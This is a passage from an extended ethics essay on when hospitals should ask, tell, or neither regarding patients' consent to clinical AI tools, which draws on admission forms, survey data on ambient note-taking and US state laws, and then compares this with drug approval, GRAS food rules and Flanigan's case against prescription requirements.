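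Delegation is therefore easiest to defend when the person can take it back. A patient may let a reviewer decide until the patient objects, but it is much more doubtful that they can agree in advance to have later objections ignored. Some delay can be acceptable. Andrea has to wait a day to get the key to her drinks cupboard back from Bob, but she set that rule herself and the wait ends. If Bob could keep the key for ever, she could no longer control his power over her.

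Withdrawing consent is harder once what a person handed over has been turned into something else. Hofmann points out that people often can't retract consent for research on living material such as organoids, small pieces of tissue grown from a donor's cells, and wants the authorization to make this explicit from the start. The same problem arises when a hospital trains an AI model on patients' records, since deleting a record afterwards doesn't remove its influence from the trained model. The patient can then only stop further use. That may be tolerable when a record is one of millions and has little influence on the model, but it is less so for tissue that carries the donor's genome.

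A more serious objection is that agreement to unknown uses is not informed. One reply is that consent can be valid when people know how little they understand and go ahead anyway. Most of us do something like this with surgeons. The reply works best when the uses stay within limits that people could have expected. Someone who gives blood for "medical research" may be thinking of cancer and might refuse its use in weapons research or commercial products. Tiered consent, in which donors choose how wide their consent is, deals with this better than unlimited consent.

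The reply doesn't help institutions that could have told people more. Legal Theory Blog's *Gilly on Consent to Clinical Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reproduces an abstract in which Travis Gilly of the Real Safety AI Foundation cites figures on software that listens to consultations and writes up the notes. Consent falls from 81.6 to 55.3 per cent when patients learn what the tool is, where the audio goes and which companies are involved. So about a third of the people who agree to a vague description would apparently refuse after a full one. The hospital already knows these facts and could state them in a few sentences. People can reasonably let a reviewer decide about unknown studies, but if they agree only because the hospital left out known facts, their agreement is not good evidence that they wanted to delegate anything.

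### The clause in the admission form

In May 2026 South County Health, a hospital system in Rhode Island, revised the two-page form that patients sign before routine or emergency care. The form, *General Consent to Treat*, also covers students, security cameras, bills and valuables. Under "Use of Technology", the patient signs a statement that the hospital may use "current and future technologies", including AI-assisted diagnostics, supervised by licensed staff. Has the patient delegated the choice of AI systems to the hospital?

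The signature is probably not a free decision to delegate, since patients usually have to sign such front-door forms to receive care. In *The Undue Burden of Modern, Computerized Global Consent Forms*, the bioethicist Klugman describes visiting a clinic for a minor injury. Klugman was used to crossing out clauses on paper forms, but the clinic's electronic form allowed no changes, and the office manager said that patients who didn't sign it couldn't see the doctor. Afterwards Klugman spent about an hour on calls and emails to opt out of the parts that allowed it. That form didn't mention AI, but a survey respondent in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* raised the same problem about AI: "If they say no, then what? No treatment?"

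The clause doesn't name a reviewer either. Licensed staff supervise the technology when they use it, but the patient doesn't learn who chose it or what evidence they required. The clause is also open-ended, because "future technologies" could include products that don't exist yet. Patients may refuse any specific test or treatment, but the clause gives them no way to accept a scan and refuse the software that analyzes it.

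The next clause in the same form covers software that transcribes the conversation between patient and doctor. It states that an outside vendor supplies the system, identifies who can see the transcript, and lets the patient withdraw consent at any time without losing care. A patient who signs it has agreed to something specific and can change her mind, whereas signing the clause on technology at most gives her notice that the hospital will decide.

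Patients sometimes delegate decisions to a hospital by choosing it. A patient who compares two hospitals before a planned operation and picks the one with the better record has entrusted it with many decisions, though probably not with the right to use any future AI system. For someone who arrives by ambulance or lives near only one hospital, being treated there is no evidence of agreement to its use of AI.

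Other institutions also blur this distinction. Hoag's *Consent to Treatment and Conditions of Treatment* has a single "Accept" box that covers both generative AI for intake, visit routing and note-taking and a monthly finance charge on overdue bills. Some forms did the same with research before they mentioned AI. UC San Diego Health's *Consent Form* (2025) lets patients refuse to join studies without any effect on their care, but asks them only to acknowledge that researchers may use their records and specimens.

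AdventHealth's *Joint Notice of Privacy Practices* (2026) is more candid because it doesn't present the hospital chain's decision as the patient's own. It tells patients that a multidisciplinary team reviews all significant uses of AI but doesn't ask them to agree, so the team's review replaces their consent. Its section on AI doesn't say who sits on the team or how a patient could challenge a decision, which anyone judging the team's authority would want to know.

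State laws differ on when a general clause is enough. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, passed in 2025, accepting a broad document that mentions AI among unrelated matters is not consent. Therapists who use AI to record or transcribe a session must tell the client in writing what the tool is for and obtain specific consent that the client can revoke. Gilly points out that the law excludes physicians, so it covers a psychiatric nurse but not a psychiatrist. The Texas Legislature's *Amend SB 1964 on third reading*, also from 2025, lets public hospitals meet their duty to disclose AI with a general statement in their consent forms. Gilly reads Texas as approving the same language that Illinois rejected. But the Texas amendment concerns disclosure and the Illinois definition concerns consent, so the two conflict less than they seem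 to, since a sentence that gives enough notice can fall far short of obtaining consent.

South County may still be entitled to use some AI diagnostics without asking each patient, just as it chooses its scanners without asking. That depends on what the software does, how well the hospital has tested it and whether the patient has a claim to decide about it, and a signature on the admission form doesn't settle any of these questions.

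## AI in hospitals: which decisions belong to the patient

South County's admission form leaves open which of the hospital's AI systems a patient has any claim to decide about. Spector-Bagdady and London suggest a way to sort them, in which the order of the steps matters:

1. A hospital may use an AI tool only if good evidence shows that it is safe, effective and fair.
2. A patient's consent can't make up for missing evidence.
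3. If a tool passes, and the choice to use it depends on what the individual patient values, the hospital should ask the patient.
4. If a tool passes but belongs to the clinical environment and affects the care of many patients, the hospital must justify it by its benefits to them rather than by anyone's consent.

### Evidence before consent

A patient who consents to surgery accepts known risks for a benefit that matters to her. The risks and benefits of an untested AI tool are less definite. Suppose a company has tested its depression chatbot only on university students, and a clinic offers it to patients in their seventies. Nobody knows the chatbot's error rate for people that age, so these patients can't weigh it when deciding whether to use the chatbot. Unlike the patients, the clinic could find out the error rate.

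Individual patients are even less able to check whether a tool is fair. Censinet's *The Informed Consent Frontier* mentions a 2019 study of a healthcare algorithm that underestimated the needs of Black patients. A dermatologist surveyed in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)* wrote that much of the AI in dermatology was not fit for skin of colour. Errors like these appear only when someone compares results across many patients, so no patient could find them by reading a consent form and thinking about her own case.

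The demand for evidence is strongest when an AI tool replaces something that already works. Patients do sometimes agree to treatments that nobody understands well, and it would be harsh to tell a dying patient who tries an experimental drug that her consent counts for nothing. But she has run out of proven treatments and knows that the drug is experimental, whereas the clinic with the chatbot could use a questionnaire or a nurse instead.

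### Private choices and shared systems

For tools that pass, Spector-Bagdady and London borrow a principle from the legal scholar Peter Schuck: the more private a choice is, and the less it affects other people, the stronger a person's right to make it. Many hospital decisions, such as standards for buying equipment, are not private in this sense. Hospitals should consider patients' preferences about these decisions, but they can't run a separate system for each patient. Patients with several hospitals to choose from also have some say, because they can pick, for example, a teaching hospital or one with a religious affiliation.

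Patients should decide whether to use the depression chatbot. Some people find it easier to admit to dark thoughts when no human is listening, and others would hate to confide in a program. Neither preference is a mistake, and an expert on chatbots knows no better than the patients which they would prefer. The clinic should ask them first, since it can offer a questionnaire to anyone who declines with almost no burden on other patients.

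The sepsis alert is different, as a hypothetical case in Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* shows. A hospital's software, VitalSign, scans sixty factors in each patient's record every fifteen minutes and alerts the nurse when it estimates the risk of sepsis at 25 per cent or more. Before the hospital bought it, nurses screened patients at the start of each shift with a less accurate calculator. One patient, Mr Park, has unusual vital signs because of his health conditions and recent surgery. He develops sepsis, but VitalSign sends no alert, and by the time the nurse notices, it is too late to save him.

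Asking Mr Park for consent would not have helped him, because he would probably have agreed. That would have been sensible, since opting out meant exchanging 96 checks a day for two or three worse ones. Only the hospital could have tested how well VitalSign worked on patients like him, warned the nurses about its weaknesses and kept the old screening as a supplement, and he might have lived if it had done so.

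Patients can't opt out of the sepsis alert only because of how a company built the software and how a hospital installed it, so the lack of an opt-out doesn't settle who should decide. If it did, a clinic could take the decision about the chatbot away from its patients just by dropping the questionnaire.

A hospital can have two good reasons for using an AI system without asking each patient. One is that patients' values hardly bear on the decision, since nearly everybody wants staff to catch sepsis early, for example. This reason doesn't justify overriding the rare patient who objects. The other is that one patient's refusal would burden the rest, as with software that sorts a radiologist's queue. In that case, the hospital can justifiably refuse to make an exception.

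### What the law requires doctors to tell patients

AI can also influence a decision that clearly belongs to the patient. In *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Cohen (2020) imagines a man with prostate cancer who must choose between surgery and active surveillance. His doctor recommends surgery and explains its risks, including incontinence and erectile dysfunction, but doesn't mention that an AI system recommended surgery after analysing his record. Cohen asks whether the man has given informed consent.

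Cohen reads US case law to mean that a doctor is generally not liable for not telling a patient that AI helped form a recommendation. Courts might decide otherwise if the patient asks, if the system is especially opaque, if it has an outsized role in the final decision, or if the hospital uses it to cut costs rather than improve health. Cohen isn't certain that doctors would be liable even in these cases.

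The prostate case is a good argument for a wider duty of disclosure. Software that ranks treatments needs a criterion, and if the criterion is length of survival, it may recommend surgery to a man who cares more about staying continent. That recommendation can be wrong for him even if the software is accurate. His doctor should tell him which criterion the software used, which takes one sentence and doesn't require explaining how the software works.

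*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* proposes a more exact test. AI's influence is material, meaning significant enough to mention, when somebody uses its output as a reason to select, exclude or prioritise a clinical option, or to decide how urgent care is. The prostate recommendation meets this test, but a spelling aid does not. The sepsis alert also meets it because it determines urgency, but the patient has no decision to make about the alert. Material influence is therefore a reason to tell patients about AI, but a reason to ask for their consent only when they have a choice to make.

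Cohen has also observed that the legal duty to disclose is probably strongest when the doctor has no good reason to believe the AI is right, but a doctor in that position shouldn't be relying on the AI.

State legislatures have begun to require healthcare organisations to disclose their use of AI, but no single US federal law requires disclosure in all cases, according to Knutsson's *AI disclosure in healthcare* (2026). Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* reports that California requires healthcare organisations to add a disclaimer to AI-generated information and explain how to reach a human. Texas has passed several disclosure laws, including SB 1188, which Censinet lists beside California's AB 3030. Scot Scoop's *California steps up with new healthcare AI regulation for the new year* reports that Illinois, Nevada, Texas and Utah have laws on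 disclosing chatbots in clinical settings. Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2026* (2026) describes these state laws as conflicting with federal deregulation, which leaves organisations that work in several states to comply with both.

Italy's Law 132 of 2025 gives patients a right to information about the use of AI in their care and leaves decisions to medical professionals. Across the EU, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation give patients grounds to ask for an explanation of an AI-driven recommendation. Ankolekar points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that neither law specifies what a meaningful explanation would contain.

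Most of these laws require hospitals to tell patients about AI but not to get their consent. Illinois is stricter with therapists, who need specific consent to record sessions. This is reasonable, since what people tell a therapist is among their most private information.

### Ask, tell or neither

Spector-Bagdady and London leave open what hospitals should tell patients about tools that don't call for consent. Michelle Mello, Danton Char and Sonnet Xu address this in a 2025 paper on ethical obligations to patients. The paper covers tools that a human oversees, according to Stanford Law School. Mello and her colleagues ask two questions about each tool.

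Whether a hospital should seek patients' consent to an AI tool, or notify them about it, depends on two questions. The first is how great the risk of physical harm is, which depends on how likely the tool's errors are to reach patients uncaught and how severe the harm could be. The second is whether patients have a meaningful opportunity to exercise agency, either by opting out or by changing their behaviour in ways that serve their interests. Stanford Law School's *Consent All the Way Down* summarises the rule as consent for tools that score high on both risk and agency, notification for tools that score high on only one, and neither for tools that score low on both.

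On this test, the depression chatbot probably calls for consent, because it could miss a suicidal patient and anyone can decline to use it. The sepsis alert probably calls for notification, because a missed case can kill but patients can't opt out. An AI-drafted email that a clinician has checked carries less risk, but Mello, Char and Xu still recommend notification, because patients who know AI drafted it are more likely to question something odd.

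Notification should cover the points Mello lists: what the tool does, roughly how it works, the clinician's role, why the organisation believes the tool improves care, how the organisation monitors it (including in subgroups of patients), and any choice the patient has. A hospital that can't explain the benefit or the monitoring isn't ready to use the tool.

The framework has a gap on privacy. Its risk question is about physical harm, while patients mostly worry about where the recording goes when software records their consultations. Mello's slides include a sample consent form for such software, but a hospital that applied the two questions mechanically might not ask for consent.

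It also depends heavily on human oversight, which the Stanford Law School commentary argues is its main weakness. Mello, Char and Xu treat a tool as low-risk if the person who reviews its output is likely to catch the errors, but they concede that overwork, unfamiliarity with the tool and automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine) can prevent this. Mr Park's case suggests a further problem. A nurse can dismiss a false alert, but when the software misses a patient there is no alert to review. Human oversight of such a tool therefore catches false alarms much better than missed cases, which are the deadly errors in sepsis.

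The commentary also argues that the framework treats patients inconsistently, but this objection is weaker than it looks. Mello, Char and Xu worry that a hospital admission already overloads patients with information, yet they hope that a daughter who knows that AI wrote her mother's nursing summary will check it for mistakes. A list of forty tools at admission would help nobody, but a line at the top of the summary saying that AI wrote it would reach the daughter while she is reading it. She may not recognise a wrong dose, but she would probably notice if the summary left out her mother's allergy.

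The objection about incentives is more serious, because hospitals sort their own tools and "neither" is the category that requires no work. The commentary cites a 2025 survey by the CHIME Foundation in which only 8 per cent of healthcare organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks, and little more than half had a formal process for approving AI before using it. An organisation without that confidence or a formal process may put a tool in the "neither" category because nobody has looked at it closely. Hospitals could reduce this risk by publishing each tool's category and their reasons for choosing it, so that outsiders could dispute the choice.

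The commentary favors leaving the evaluation to intermediaries who act for patients, such as a fiduciary with enforceable duties, but acknowledges that these don't yet exist in healthcare. Such an intermediary could have asked hard questions about VitalSign, but not decided whether a particular patient would rather talk to a chatbot or a nurse.

The disagreement arises partly because telling patients about AI can serve several purposes. The White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* includes a right to notice and explanation. In *Patient Consent and The Right to Notice and Explanation of AI Systems*, Hurley, Lang and Kostick-Quenet (2025) identify three functions this right could have in healthcare: notifying patients about their care, educating them and promoting trust, and meeting the standards of informed consent. A sign in the ward would notify patients of the sepsis alert. It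 would educate them only if somebody could answer their questions, and it would not amount to consent.

The right also needs a limit. In *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency*, Ellertson and Sharp (2025) ask whether a hospital that uses AI to choose its hand sanitiser supplier should say so on every bottle. It obviously shouldn't. They also note that the same diagnostic model might read a scan by itself, or run in the background and alert the doctor only when its reading differs from theirs, and that patients may feel differently about the two. A notice that only names the software wouldn't tell patients which way it is being used.

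### What patients say they want

Patients' opinions are good evidence of what they find significant and where their values differ, but can't settle which decisions belong to them. Mello, Char and Xu cite recent US surveys in which 60 per cent of adults said they would be uncomfortable with their physician relying on AI, and only a third trusted health systems to use it responsibly. According to Stanford Law School, 63 per cent of respondents in another survey said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified about AI in their care.

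The phrase "relying on" in these questions suggests a doctor who defers to the machine, and people might be more comfortable with one who consults it. People may also want to be notified when AI is used without wanting a veto over it.

*Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* reports on online focus groups in late 2022, in which 42 US patients discussed four examples of AI, including a monitor for sepsis after surgery. Two-thirds said it was important to be told about every use of AI in their care, and the same share wanted a part in deciding whether to use it. Some, however, were happy not to hear about AI that schedules appointments. One patient wanted to know how the care team used AI but would leave the decision to the team, because they were better qualified. Another insisted on deciding even if the machine was completely accurate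 and better than a human. Better evidence would satisfy the patient who defers, but the one who insists is claiming what Enoch calls sovereignty, which does not depend on how accurate the machine is.

For *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, Rainey, McFadden and Gill (2026) interviewed seven members of the public and six clinicians in Northern Ireland, where the lung cancer service did not yet use AI. The interviewees disagreed about consent. One member of the public compared AI to a colleague whom the doctor consults, and saw no need to consent as long as a qualified person made the final decision. A retired doctor wanted staff to tell patients about the AI. A radiographer thought staff did not need to announce a tool of proven accuracy, because an irrational fear of computers might lead some patients to make the wrong decision.

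The radiographer's worry has some support. HealthDay's *Adults Prefer Messages Written by AI in Communication With Doctors* (2025) reports a Duke University survey of 1,455 adults, who mildly preferred AI-drafted replies to human ones but were more satisfied when told that a human had written the reply. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised British study in which people judged an imaginary consent conversation. About 60 per cent were satisfied when they thought AI had supported it, compared with more than 93 per cent when the researchers attributed the same conversation to a doctor.

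Disclosure harms patients if an AI label leads them to refuse a better tool. But if the choice is theirs, hiding the tool so that they will accept it is hard paternalism, because a dislike of machines is a preference and not a misunderstanding. A hospital may correct a false belief about the tool's accuracy, but it must then accept the patient's decision. This problem is smaller where patients have no choice to make, because a notice about a sepsis alert can worry them but can't lead them to refuse it.

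Becker's Hospital Review reports that UC San Diego Health adds a line to AI-drafted messages telling patients that part of the message "was generated automatically" and that a named physician reviewed and edited it. The health system's AI committee debated whether this was necessary, since doctors use other shortcuts without mentioning them, but thought patients might notice if a reply didn't sound like their doctor. The line is honest about who is responsible, but it would be more informative if it mentioned AI.

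### The note-taking study

The best evidence on what affects patients' decisions concerns software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The fall in agreement that Gilly cites comes from a study of this software at NYU Langone Health in New York. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, observed and interviewed 18 clinicians and surveyed 103 patients who had already encountered the software. Of these patients, 84 (81.6 per cent) agreed to its use when given a brief description, and 57 (55.3 per cent) agreed when given a longer one.

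The longer description added information about the AI's features, data storage and the involvement of companies all at once, so nobody can tell which of them changed people's minds, although Censinet attributes the fall to the details about data storage. Other answers suggest that the companies' involvement mattered. Sixty-one of the patients did not want the vendor to have their data, and one was fine with new technology as long as nobody sold personal data to third parties.

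Information is legally material if a reasonable patient would regard it as significant in deciding whether to accept a procedure. Surveys that ask people what they want to know are a weak test of this, because people lose nothing by saying yes. In the same study, 99 of the 103 patients rated where the audio goes as important or very important to their decision, yet more than half agreed to the software after reading the fuller description. The 27 patients who no longer agreed after reading it are better evidence, because the information apparently changed their decision.

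Even this evidence is limited, because people may become suspicious of any long description, whatever it contains. One doctor in the study said that the asking itself causes suspicion. To separate these effects, researchers could test all eight combinations of including or omitting the three kinds of information, with the shorter descriptions padded to the same length. The patients were also mostly graduates who had volunteered to give feedback, and they were responding to a survey rather than to a doctor.

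Refusal rates may depend heavily on how patients are told about the software. Lawrence and colleagues cite an evaluation at the health system Kaiser Permanente, covering more than 2.5 million uses of similar software, in which fewer than 0.5 per cent of patients refused after a standard notice such as a sign or a spoken explanation. In the New York survey, 46 of 103 patients did not agree once they had the fuller description. Kaiser's patients may have been happier with the software, but a sign leaves out most of the details that put people off in New York, and refusing in person is awkward. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" one physician asked. Very low refusal rates are so poor evidence that patients approve.

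The hospital can respond to a fall like this by asking patients properly, since recording a consultation is a matter of patient preference and the doctor can always type the notes instead. Lawrence and colleagues recommend telling patients before the visit and again just before it starts, keeping this consent separate from general forms, and perhaps letting patients accept recording for a routine visit but not for a conversation about mental health. That last option would be useful, because 65 of the patients said recording wouldn't change their behaviour at a routine physical, but 42 said they would censor themselves about sexual health and 53 about illicit activity.

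The hospital can also remove some of the reasons for refusing. If patients object to a company keeping their recordings, the hospital can insist on a contract that forbids it, which no single patient could negotiate. Mello advises hospitals to take advantage of a buyer's market when dealing with AI developers. England's National Health Service has approved 19 suppliers of this software, whereas in the United States it falls outside the definition of a medical device, as Rice University's *Who's writing your medical record?* explains. Such approval could also reassure patients about security and accuracy, but doctors wouldn't learn from it which patients mind being recorded.

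The review *For the record* cites a survey in which only 59 per cent of general practitioners routinely sought patients' consent for ambient AI software and only 66 per cent had read its terms and conditions. Patients disagree on how often doctors should ask. In *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*, a survey of 54 patients, 24 wanted to be asked every time, six were content to agree once for all future visits, and 12 preferred that doctors not use the software at all.

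### Patients who refuse

A nurse in the Northern Ireland interviews asked what happens if a patient says no to AI that is embedded in the process. If staff have no alternative to offer, they shouldn't ask for consent as if the patient had a choice. A consent form for a tool that will run anyway is worse than a plain notice, because it leads the patient to believe she can refuse. The hospital should tell her that the tool is in use and where to complain.

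Before a hospital accepts that patients can't opt out of an AI system, it should find out why. Software that sorts a shared queue can't leave one patient out. But a sepsis alert scores each patient separately, so a developer could probably add a way to turn it off for individual patients if hospitals asked before buying. That option would rarely be used, and nurses would have to know which patients the software wasn't monitoring, so a hospital might reasonably decide that it would cause too many mistakes to be worth having. That is a judgement about safety, and the hospital should defend it as one instead of telling patients that the technology makes opting out impossible.

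Some patients object to AI on principle, and better evidence of its accuracy won't change their minds. The newsletter of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 argues against AI tools in healthcare partly because they relieve the pressure on underfunded hospitals only temporarily and create incentives to make it worse. A patient who refuses an AI note-taker for that reason is declining to take part in something she thinks harmful, as people do when they boycott a product. The doctor can type the notes instead, so the hospital should accept her refusal without asking her to justify it.

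*Artificial Intelligence in Telemedicine* proposes that patients should be able to have their clinical decisions reviewed solely by humans, with no effect on the quality or availability of care. A hospital can't always promise that when AI helps with diagnosis. Suppose a radiologist finds eight out of ten early cancers alone and nine out of ten with the software. A reading without the software is then worse care, and no policy can make it equal. The hospital can still promise not to punish a patient for refusing the software, for example by sending her to the back of the queue. It should tell her that refusing makes a missed cancer more likely and then respect her decision, as it would if she refused the scan.

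A patient's claim to a human-only reading weakens when it burdens others. If such a reading takes twice as long and the department has a long waiting list, staff could handle a few requests but perhaps not hundreds. The hospital could then offer human-only readings when staff are free, though the patient may wait longer for hers. It would be wrong to make other patients wait longer for their results so that she can avoid the software. She can also refuse any treatment that follows an alert, because that decision is already hers.

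### Tools that nobody has proved yet

A strict reading of Spector-Bagdady and London's first step would rule out every new tool, because a hospital could use only proven tools and could prove a tool only by using it. Hospitals can partly avoid this problem by testing a tool before it affects anybody. For example, they can run a sepsis alert for several months without showing nurses its predictions, then compare the predictions with what happened to the patients. This can show how many cases the software would have missed, but not whether nurses would have acted on its alerts in time.

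Finding out whether an alert tool helps requires a study in which staff receive the alerts. Consent has a proper role in such a study that it lacks in routine care. The researchers can truthfully say they don't know whether the tool helps, and patients can decide whether to take part on those terms, unless an ethics committee has waived consent. This is consistent with the rule that consent can't replace evidence, because the study exists to produce the evidence.

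One member of the public interviewed in Northern Ireland thought people should probably have a choice while hospitals are testing AI and building confidence in it, but not once it has become the proven first step. Koliou and colleagues report a similar distinction in legal analyses from the United States, Britain and Germany, under which doctors may owe patients more detailed disclosure while the use of AI is experimental or transitional.

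It is hard to say when the transition ends. Ellertson and Sharp note that developers often adjust healthcare AI after hospitals start using it, and Koliou and colleagues warn that performance may decline in a new setting, where patients and clinical practice differ. A sepsis alert that worked in a city teaching hospital may do worse in a rural one with older patients. Hospitals should therefore decide in advance what result would end the trial period and which later changes in the software or patients would restart it. Mello suggests asking developers how closely their training data match the hospital's own patients, what the tool does badly, and whether similar hospitals will share their results. If the developer can't answer, the tool is still experimental at that hospital, even if a regulator has cleared it for sale.

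## Approval, certification and prohibition: the examples of drugs and food

After a regulator clears a product for sale, someone still has to decide whether a particular person will use it. Drug and food regulators have had most of a century to work out who should decide, and they have settled on very different arrangements.

### Who decides about a drug

Under premarket approval, a company may not sell a product until a reviewer has approved it. For American drugs the reviewer is the FDA, which judges whether a drug's benefits justify its risks for the patients who would take it. Congress gave the agency this power in 1938, after a liquid antibacterial called elixir sulfanilamide killed 107 people. After the thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s, companies also had to show that their drugs worked. Approval is a form of gating, since the FDA rules out some drugs and doctors and patients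 choose from the rest.

A prescription rule adds a doctor, who can judge whether the drug suits a particular patient, given her allergies and other medicines. The doctor must agree to prescribe the drug, and the patient must agree to take it.

Labelling leaves the choice to the buyer and regulates what she is told before she makes it. Regulators often move a drug into this category once people have used it safely for years. In *Often, Doctor Knows Best*, part of a 2017 debate in the Cato Institute's online magazine, Cato Unbound, Klugman recalls needing a prescription for allergy pills and acid reflux drugs that are now on open shelves. Many countries also keep some drugs "behind the counter", where the buyer must speak to a pharmacist but not a doctor. The United States moved the decongestant Sudafed there from the open shelves because people were buying it to make methamphetamine.

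Patients must still consent to an approved drug because approval is a judgment about a whole population. Suppose a chemotherapy drug adds two years of life on average and leaves most women who take it infertile. A woman who badly wants children may be right to refuse it even if the FDA was right to approve it. Approval means only that a doctor can reasonably offer her the drug.

Approval can also work well while consent fails. Alison Bateman-House, another bioethicist in the Cato Unbound debate, describes a doctor who tells a patient that she needs a different antidepressant and prescribes one that has passed every test. The patient has not given informed consent, because the doctor did not mention the drug's risks, alternatives or cost, or that she would have to wean herself off it to stop taking it.

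### Who decides about food

People eat additives every day, usually without being asked for consent. Bateman-House points out that governments also fluoridate water and ban trans fats from restaurant food without asking each resident. Anyone who doesn't want fluoride has to move or find another source of water. A city can't run a separate water supply for each household, so the justification for fluoridation is similar to the one for a hospital's shared systems.

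Shoppers could decide about each jar of packaged food, but a supermarket sells thousands of products, and asking them to consent to every emulsifier would repeat the problem of cookie banners. Reviewers therefore assess general safety, while labels let shoppers account for their own needs. Most people ignore the label, but someone with an allergy or a religious diet reads it closely. This is a sensible way to divide the work, provided that somebody does the vetting.

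In the United States, the company selling a food ingredient often decides whether it needs approval. Congress required approval for food additives in 1958 but exempted substances that qualified experts generally recognize as safe (GRAS). Beveridge & Diamond's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026) explains that a manufacturer can decide for itself that an ingredient is GRAS, without telling the FDA. According to Grocery Dive, a company can rely on the conclusion of a panel of scientific experts.

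The exemption makes sense for vinegar, since a review would tell nobody anything new, but much less sense for a novel ingredient. "Generally recognized" means that experts at large believe the ingredient is safe. A panel that the maker chose can't establish this if the maker keeps the panel's reasoning to itself, and outside experts can hardly recognize an ingredient as safe when they don't know that it exists. The shopper is worse off than the patient with the sepsis alert, because the maker sells the ingredient it vouches for, while the hospital doesn't sell the software.

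In March 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., directed the FDA to explore abolishing this self-affirmation, as NutraIngredients' *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notifications* (2026) reports. The rule the FDA proposed on 11 August 2026 would not abolish it, but would require makers to notify the agency of their conclusions. Morrison Foerster's *FDA Publishes Proposed Rule to Mandate GRAS Notification* (2026) notes that makers would still not need the agency's approval. They could sell an ingredient before sending the notice and while the FDA reviewed it, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Self-GRAS No More?* (2026).

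Companies would file a shorter form for ingredients already on the market, which Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026) describes as essentially a notification of the facts and use of the substance. The penalty for failing to notify would be mild. The FDA would take the failure into account when choosing which ingredients to review after sale (Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026)). The agency is taking comments until 9 December 2026, and companies would have about twenty months to comply once it published a final rule, according to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?* (2026). The Food Lawyers report that lawyers expect a court challenge and that some states are pursuing their own GRAS laws.

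The proposal would end the secrecy but not the conflict of interest. Disclosure would help because the FDA can't investigate an ingredient it doesn't know about, and companies will probably be more careful with conclusions that a government scientist may read. But the FDA would often be looking for problems in food that people were already eating.

### Flanigan's argument

The rules for food may require too little of reviewers, but the philosopher Jessica Flanigan thinks the rules for drugs give them too much power. In *Three arguments against prescription requirements* (2012), she compares two people with diabetes. Debbie's doctor advises insulin, but she doesn't want to live by a schedule and decides to try diet and exercise. Danny's doctor advises diet and exercise, but he finds them a chore and wants insulin. Both reject medical advice and accept a risk to their own health, but the law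 protects Debbie's right to refuse insulin and forbids Danny from getting it without a prescription.

Her argument runs as follows:

1. A competent and informed patient may refuse treatment, even when refusing is a medical mistake.
2. Three reasons support this right: respecting refusals leads to better health overall, patients know best what suits their lives as a whole, and patients have authority over their own bodies.
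3. The same reasons apply to a patient who wants a drug that a doctor or regulator advises against.
4. So patients have a right to take risky drugs without permission.
5. So officials may test drugs, publish the results and certify the good ones, but they may not ban the rest.

In her 2012 essay, Flanigan argues only against prescription rules. She extends the conclusion to premarket approval in *Respect Patients' Choices to Self-Medicate*, published in Cato Unbound, and in her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* (2017).

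Flanigan concedes that a right to refuse something doesn't by itself give anyone a right to get it. People may turn down membership of an exclusive club, for instance, without being entitled to join. The argument therefore depends on whether the reasons for informed consent in Debbie's case also apply to Danny's.

Her evidence on health comes mainly from a 1987 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who compared middle-income countries that enforced prescription rules with others that did not. Deaths from poisoning were 50 to 100 per cent higher in the countries with enforcement. Peltzman's explanation was that people take strong drugs more readily when a doctor has endorsed them. Eyal, in *Reconciling informed consent with prescription drug requirements*, replies that all three studies behind this part of her case received financial or practical help from drug makers or bodies close to them.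 The main one received money from an endowment that the Lilly family built from shares in its drug company. The results may still be true, but they need independent support. The comparison was also rough, because the countries with enforcement included Japan and those without it included Egypt, and the two may not record poisonings equally well.

Flanigan's claim that patients know best what suits them is harder to answer. She imagines a student with heavy deadlines and a rich man with attention deficit disorder and nothing to do. Doctors may prescribe the stimulant Adderall only to the rich man, although the student might gain more from it. Yet surgeons perform cosmetic operations that carry real risks and have no medical benefit. The FDA can measure how often a drug damages the heart, but whether a benefit is worth that risk depends on a person's values, on which the agency has no special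 expertise.

Eyal doesn't dispute this, but thinks it calls for different rules for different drugs. Asthma inhalers and the morning-after pill could be sold more freely, because they are fairly safe and many people need them quickly. Opioids should stay on prescription, because misuse was killing 11,000 Americans a year at the time and few people need them except for a medical condition.

Regulators can also ask patients about their values. Bateman-House cites the Maestro system, an implant that makes the stomach feel full. It missed its target in a clinical trial, but the FDA surveyed obese patients, found that they would accept the risks for the weight loss the device did produce, and approved it in 2015. This is better than guessing, but the agency still has to make one decision for everyone, including the patients who disagreed.

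### Is refusing different from demanding?

Flanigan considers authority over one's own body her strongest reason, and it has drawn the most criticism. Quong (2022) argues in *On Flanigan's Pharmaceutical Freedom* that one can consistently accept informed consent and deny a right to self-medicate. As Taylor (2022) summarises the argument in *Special Issue on Jessica Flanigan's Pharmaceutical Freedom*, informed consent may exist to protect bodily integrity. Injecting Debbie against her will violates her bodily integrity, but refusing to sell Danny insulin does not violate his.

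Eyal makes a similar point with a thief stealing pills. We may usually stop him from taking them off the shelf, but usually may not force them out of his mouth. Most people see an intrusion into the body as a deep insult and a closed pharmacy as a nuisance. Eyal thinks these perceptions matter even where they are philosophically confused, because people treated in ways widely seen as degrading suffer real shame and exclusion. Courts draw a similar line. Gatter (2010) reads US constitutional law as probably protecting people from unwanted bodily invasions but not giving them a right to well-informed treatment decisions. In England a patient may refuse any treatment and choose among those a doctor offers, but can't insist on one the doctor hasn't offered.

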